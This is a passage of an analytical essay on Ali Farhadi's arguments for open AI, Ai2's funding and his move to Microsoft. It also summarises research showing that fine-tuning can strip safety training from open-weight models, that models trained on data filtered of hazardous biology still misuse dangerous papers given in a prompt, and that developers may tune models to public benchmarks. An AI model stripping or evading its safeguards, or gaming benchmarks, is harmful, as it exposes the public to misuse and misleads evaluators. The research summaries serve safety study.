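The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by Yoshua Bengio and dozens of other researchers, describes both benefits and risks of releasing model weights, in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote. Public weights let researchers around the world improve a model and fix its flaws. Public weights may also help people misuse the model, and the developer cannot withdraw every copy once people have downloaded them. Safety training is a weak protection because users can undo existing safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer.

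Farhadi gave a partial answer in the keynote. He said that once developers let a model learn harmful information, they will struggle to control it, so they should combine open data with evaluation from the start. He did not test this idea, but O'Brien and colleagues did, using biological information that could help someone make a weapon.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using a strict filter that removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In a gentler version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that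 had been filtered out, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

So Farhadi was right about this kind of knowledge. But the filtered models could still use a dangerous paper if someone put it in the prompt, and none of the defenses the researchers tried withstood such prompts combined with fine-tuning.

Filtering also seems to work badly for toxicity, which was Farhadi's example. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the reason is that a model learns precise scientific facts from a few documents but does not need precise knowledge to be toxic.

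Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reported that the company removed cyber-related data to limit the model's hacking ability but kept general coding skills. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points, after other improvements had raised it by about 57.

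Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it depends so much on ordinary programming. A developer can leave out virology and still have a good coding model, but cannot easily leave out hacking knowledge without also losing knowledge that programmers need.

Farhadi could call the threat hypothetical in 2024, but that is much harder to say now that a downloadable model can solve four out of five of these tasks. Moonshot, like Farhadi, argues that openness helps defenders because more organizations can find and fix flaws in their own software, including neglected older systems. That may be true, but they have to fix the flaws before attackers exploit them, and organizations that neglect their systems are unlikely to act quickly.

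Developers can also filter their data without publishing it, and O'Brien and colleagues think filtering could help closed models too. Publishing the data lets outsiders check the work. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering by 2025, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Outsiders also can't verify what Moonshot says it left out of Kimi's training data. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but held back their dataset of filtered text as a precaution. Farhadi's definition of an open model makes no exception for data that is dangerous to publish.

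### Approaching AI like a scientist

In February 2026, shortly before he left Ai2, Farhadi returned to the crow and the fisherman in his Columbia lecture. He had first used the video about ten years before the 2023 keynote, when he was asked to name a problem that AI would not solve within a decade. At the keynote, he joked that he had failed the assignment. An AI model could describe much of the video, although it misidentified a stick as a knife and missed the fisherman's intention. He then gave the description to GPT-4 and prompted it to imagine being the crow. Its answer was to fly to the hole and look for shiny things, which still missed the crow's goal and the sequence of actions needed to reach it.

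At Columbia he used the crow to question what researchers mean by reasoning. He said they usually associate it with solving math problems or explaining an answer step by step, but in the physical world reasoning often takes the form of action. Researchers had therefore begun to record how software agents move through a space to complete a task, as a physical counterpart to a written chain of thought. Young also quotes him warning that breakthroughs "do not come from shortcuts or quick hacks" and hoping that the scientists in the room would reject the "hacker mentality".

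One experiment from the keynote shows the kind of science he prefers. Psychologists had found that infants of about four to six months show surprise when an apple passes behind a screen and something else comes out. Farhadi's team trained agents to play hide-and-seek in simulated houses, then measured their surprise in a similar test, in which an apple disappeared and a car came out. The team found the same pattern.

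But the history of AI does not fit his advice very well, because researchers have sometimes found methods that worked before they understood them. In the keynote he said that nobody would have predicted how much models could learn from guessing the next word, and that nobody could yet explain it. He also could not fully explain why blending the weights of several models works, though the technique had produced the most accurate single model on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark.

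Farhadi is even more dismissive of the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In October 2024 he called it "marketing jargon" that "doesn't make any technical sense", and joked that any student of his who used it would graduate six months late. When GeekWire asked him about it again in August 2026, while he was running Microsoft's Superintelligence team, he said, "I don't understand what that means".

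He has a point, since without an agreed test nobody can say whether a company has built AGI. But people can measure dangerous abilities without defining AGI. Moonshot's hacking test measures one, and the score more than doubled from one Kimi model to the next.

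## Nonprofit independence, competition and the move to Microsoft

When Farhadi explained to The AI Economy in October 2024 how Ai2 differed from OpenAI, Google and Meta, he first said that it had no shareholders and no founders out to "build the next billion dollars" from a chatbot. That left it free to be "anti-hype, anti-buzzword" and careful about its claims. He made a similar point on the GeekWire Podcast in February 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek was in the news for its R1 model. Asked why the world had not seen an "Ai2 moment", he replied that Ai2 was "not selling anything", according to GeekWire, and that the moment it wanted was "when a problem is solved".

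A company that sells AI gains from exaggerating what its models can do, but a nonprofit also competes for donors, staff and attention. Farhadi did some promotion himself. In the 2024 interview he said that Ai2 had "probably" won more best-paper awards than any other institute of its size. When Ai2 released Olmo 3 a year later, he said that it "proves that openness and performance can advance together", though GeekWire reported that the commercial models it beat were ones like Llama 3.1, which was then 16 months old.

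He also saw Ai2 as "a mediator" between companies, nonprofits and the public sector. He thought other nonprofits were too small or "a little too tired" to make much difference, while Ai2 was as capable as the companies but didn't share their motives. To mediate, Ai2 needed enough money to build models that companies would take seriously.

Ai2's researchers were already productive, releasing 111 models in 2024. Farhadi wanted them to learn how to get "from a model to a solution", starting with the Cancer AI Alliance, where he called any step forward "a risk worth taking". The alliance fits his case for a nonprofit better than his case for openness. Ai2 helps the cancer centers train models on clinical data without exposing patient records, so nobody can publish that data, but his definition of an open model requires publishing the training data.

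### Who paid for Ai2

Ai2 had funders but no shareholders. In 2023 the institute and Paul Allen's estate were working on a ten-year plan that assumed more money from both the estate and outside fundraising. GeekWire noted that Ai2 did not disclose the outcome when it announced Farhadi's appointment. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia chose Ai2 for their $152 million program, which comes to about $30 million a year, less than a third of Ai2's 2022 budget. Google Cloud was already a partner in the cancer work.

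Nvidia sells the chips people use to train open models, and Google rents out computing power, so both gain when more people build their own models. This gives them a reason to support Ai2's work as it is, and there is no sign that either changed what Ai2 published. The funder that Ai2's founder, Paul Allen, left behind still had the most power over the institute.

### One model or many

At the October 2024 panel, Farhadi said he did not believe in a world where one model "serves all the needs". Later that month, he told The AI Economy that a model built to do everything would be good "80 percent to 85 percent of the time", which is enough for a demonstration but not for a product. He expected "a ginormous ocean of models", each built to do certain things well. Asha Sharma of Microsoft agreed with him on the panel, saying that almost all of her customers with AI in production used more than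 one model, according to Madrona's transcript.

Developers still mix models. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. They may simply be saving money, though, by sending easy tasks to a cheap model. A better test of Farhadi's claim is whether one model is best at everything, and in September 2026 none was. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 went straight to first place in a contest where developers vote on website code. Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 led it by 92 points on professional knowledge work. On the usual Elo scale, which converts a difference in ratings into a chance of winning, that means

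1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63,

so a judge comparing the two would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

But both are general-purpose models, so they show that no single model is best at everything without showing that specialized models will take over. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks, and that this will draw investment into efficient models for particular fields. If that happens, Farhadi will also have been right about specialized models.

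### How far open models trail

Farhadi told the same panel that the gap between open and closed models was shrinking fast, which was true at the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored models from 2023 and 2024 against the best results of their era, which it set at 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, two months after the panel, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

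The gap has not kept shrinking at that rate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Country | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
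| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Since no newer open model had replaced Kimi, its lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

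Other measures give different lags. Epoch AI, a research group, once put the average at three months, but its newer estimate is four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One would expect that difference if developers had tuned their models to the public questions, the sort of thing Farhadi complained about. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, whereas Raschka puts R1 further behind than either Llama 3.1 or Kimi K3. The trend therefore depends a good deal on the benchmark, but the rapid narrowing of 2024 is over.

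A lag of a few months can still matter a lot. Interconnects argues that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". All these figures are for open-weight models, which Farhadi does not count as open. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable releases came with the training data information that even the Open Source Initiative's looser definition requires.

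Farhadi's other claim, that small models were catching up with big ones, depends on which big ones he meant. Small models do overtake old large ones, but by then newer large ones are better. In Mozilla's report, the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top model on a leading index, and the best that runs on one server scored ten points below. But the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about 60-fold in 45 months.

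### Molmo's 700,000 images

Farhadi's favorite example of a small effort beating a big one was Molmo, Ai2's family of models for images and text. He told The AI Economy that it outperformed Meta's Llama models after training on 600,000 or 700,000 images, where Meta had used 6 billion pairs of images and text. He gave the ratio as 0.0001, and the arithmetic is right:

600,000 / 6,000,000,000 = 0.0001.

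The comparison is misleading, however, because Ai2 did not train Molmo from nothing. Molmo sees through CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI had already trained on about 400 million pairs of images and text. Counting those pairs gives

400,700,000 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07,

or about one-fifteenth of Meta's data instead of one ten-thousandth. If Meta's figure also leaves out the earlier training of its own encoder, the true ratio is lower, but nowhere near 0.0001. The largest Molmo also took its language model from Alibaba's Qwen2, whose training data is not public.

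He also said that the 1B version of Molmo beat a model 12 times its size. That version has about 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token, so it is fast for its size but larger than its name suggests.

Ai2's main achievement was the data. Ai2 paid people to describe images in detail, and the combined model learned a great deal from a fairly small number of good descriptions. This supports Farhadi's slogan that "less is the new more", at least for a developer who can start from components that others have trained on far more data.

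### DeepSeek and the American lead

On the podcast, Farhadi celebrated DeepSeek's success as "a proof point that open source will win". DeepSeek had released R1's weights under a permissive license and published a paper on its methods, but it did not release its training data. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists DeepSeek under open weights and Ai2 under open source. By the definition Farhadi gave the Senate, R1 was a closed model. Its success showed that a company could give away its weights and still compete with the leaders, but it is little evidence of whether publishing the data helps.

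GeekWire added that parts of DeepSeek's approach "followed in the footsteps" of Ai2's Tülu 3, citing reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a problem with a known answer, such as a sum, and a program checks the result. Only correct attempts are rewarded, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. Ai2 described this method first, in November 2024, two months before R1. But DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, and used it to train R1. Ai2's work could have had some influence on R1, but the dates don't establish that it did.

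Farhadi said the United States had "only one way" to keep its edge in AI, which was to promote open work, because no amount of money could make up for the speed of a worldwide community. Nearly two years later, the best publicly available model is American and closed, so the country evidently had another way to keep its edge, at least for that long.

He has a better case if the edge means supplying the models that everyone else builds on. OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many models, and eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 had open weights. Mozilla reported that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The open-weight models from 2026 on Lambert's timeline are also all Chinese, and he thinks the United States is losing its hold on the science of AI because its companies are so closed.

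However, Farhadi did not explain why the United States would gain more from open research than its rivals. Open research speeds up everyone who reads it. If DeepSeek did learn from Tülu 3, a Chinese company was using an American method within two months of its publication. Ai2 was learning from DeepSeek in return, which is good for science, but a country only keeps a lead if it gains more from the exchange than its rivals do.

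### The $10 billion model

At the Cerebral Valley panel in June 2024, speakers discussed whether new models would soon cost $10 billion or more. "I question the $10 billion," Farhadi said, according to Newcomer. "We haven't even explored optimizing." Jonathan Frankle of Databricks said his company's program had cost just $5 million at first. He estimated that Llama 3 cost around $300 million, and Meta's Laurens van der Maaten did not dispute that figure.

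Olmo 3 later showed how much optimizing could save. The computing time needed to train a model is

total GPU-hours = GPU-hours per token × number of tokens,

where a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor. Ai2 said Olmo 3's base model needed 2.5 times fewer GPU-hours per token than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GeekWire put much of this down to training on fewer tokens, in some cases a sixth as many as rivals used, but that cannot reduce the cost of each token. It is a separate saving. A rival that matched Llama's cost per token and used six times as many tokens would need 2.5 × 6 = 15 times as much computing time.

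A rich company can use the same techniques, though, and spend the savings on a bigger model. GeekWire wrote in March 2026 that frontier companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing. That is annual spending, not the price of one model, so Farhadi's doubts about the $10 billion may have been justified. But Ai2 could not have kept up even if models cost far less. Its whole five-year program with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia is worth about half of what Frankle thought Llama 3 had cost.

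### Leaving Ai2

Ai2 announced on 12 March 2026 that Farhadi was stepping down, and he left the next day. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that they had been discussing it for about six months. Hilf said that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to ask whether trying to keep up with the biggest technology companies was the best use of philanthropic money.

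In his own statement, Farhadi said Ai2 was entering its next phase "from a position of real strength" and pointed to more than 300 models and other releases, with over 33 million downloads. He did not mention cost. Hilf agreed that the institute was stable. All of its programs for 2026 had full funding, which Farhadi had wanted to secure before he left.

Ai2's funding after 2026 was less certain. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, was switching from covering Ai2's general budget each year to considering individual proposals. They expected the fund, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions, to favor practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

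If those accounts are right, they undercut Farhadi's case for a nonprofit more than anything a critic had said. He had argued that without shareholders Ai2 could do what companies would not, but it could do so only as long as its main donor wanted the same thing.

Later in March he announced that he was joining Microsoft. On LinkedIn he called it a chance to find out "what becomes possible when AI is built from within a frontier ecosystem". He also wrote that Microsoft had "all the pieces to win in this AI race", including data, search, software and the large companies that depend on it every day. This emphasis on winning differed from his time as a nonprofit director, when he had said that the moment he was after was a solved problem.

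Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, went to Microsoft with Farhadi, as did Ranjay Krishna, who had led Molmo, and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer. In May, GeekWire found six more former Ai2 researchers at Microsoft: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. That made at least ten people, counting Farhadi, and included the core of the OLMo team. Ai2 called it "a small number of departures".

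### The August 2026 interview

Five months into the new job, Farhadi told GeekWire that AI was moving from a "Frontier Lab" era to a "Frontier Ecosystem" era. Training a strong model was no longer enough, he said. A company also had to connect it to its customers' data and software, and customers had to trust the result. He expected companies to compete on cost, reliability, specialization and deployment at scale more than on size and benchmark scores.

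His team builds general models and specialized ones, including some for coding and cybersecurity, and is working with the Mayo Clinic on a healthcare model based on the clinic's data. If a narrower model can match a bigger one "at a fraction of a cost", he said, "it's just a no-brainer". He had been making this argument about an ocean of models since 2024, and it carried over to Microsoft more easily than his other ideas.

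His thinking about data has changed more. Microsoft offers "frontier tuning", which adapts a model to a customer while keeping the customer's data and know-how out of models that others use. Farhadi said people used to equate a company's intellectual property with its data, but had since learned that it is "also how you work". He wants customers to stay in control of both. A hospital has good reason to want that control, but at Ai2 he had asked developers to publish their data and methods so that others could build on them.

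Farhadi said he was still "a big advocate of open source". He said the industry had changed since his time at Ai2 because there were now more credible Western open-source models and businesses forming around them. He did not rule out an open or open-weight release from Microsoft, but GeekWire saw no sign of one in the near term. His reasoning is odd coming from him, because most of the new Western models are open-weight, which he used to say was not enough, and the team that made one of the few fully open model families now works for Microsoft.

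It is also unclear how widely people at Microsoft share Farhadi's view that size matters less. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, John Langford (2026) writes that Microsoft moved his research group in September into Microsoft AI, the division that includes Farhadi's team. He found the division's core philosophy to be "scaling, and aggressively not research", and left. Langford was unhappy with the reorganization and gives only one side of the dispute, and he does not mention Farhadi. Still, a division with that philosophy would be a surprising place for Farhadi, who told students at Columbia in February to avoid shortcuts and approach AI like scientists.

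### Ai2 since March

Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive, as he had when Etzioni left in 2022. The board was still looking for a permanent successor in May. Hilf wanted someone with scientific depth, experience running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and admitted that few people have all three. Clark promised longer-term research, open models and applied work. Noah Smith, who leads the program with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, stayed. The program's new computing cluster began running that spring.

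The newer projects suit a smaller budget. On 4 November, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and another $1.8 million in cloud credits, according to Bishop (2026) in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model*. The funding is for turning NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open tool for projecting the climate five to 50 years ahead. Ai2 plans to add the ocean to the model, make it reliable in a warmer world and release its training code.

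On 30 November, Ai2 began a week of four releases with Olmicro, five small language models that share one design and training recipe. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as OLMo 2 32B. Ai2 also released the models' checkpoints, so researchers can see at what size and stage of training an ability appears, then try a different recipe from that point. This work doesn't require billions in spending, and few companies have a commercial reason to do it. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced the next day's release, a fully open research agent with 4 billion parameters that learned to search in simulated environments instead of on the live web.

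Ai2 is also hiring for more applied work. *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertises a post on CellOLMo, a project that will combine language models with data on individual brain cells, starting with an atlas of Alzheimer's disease. Ai2's robotics team, under Dieter Fox, plans to build a single open framework in 2027 for training robots in simulation and transferring what they learn to real machines, according to the job posting *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics*. Farhadi's simulated houses were an early attempt at the same problem.
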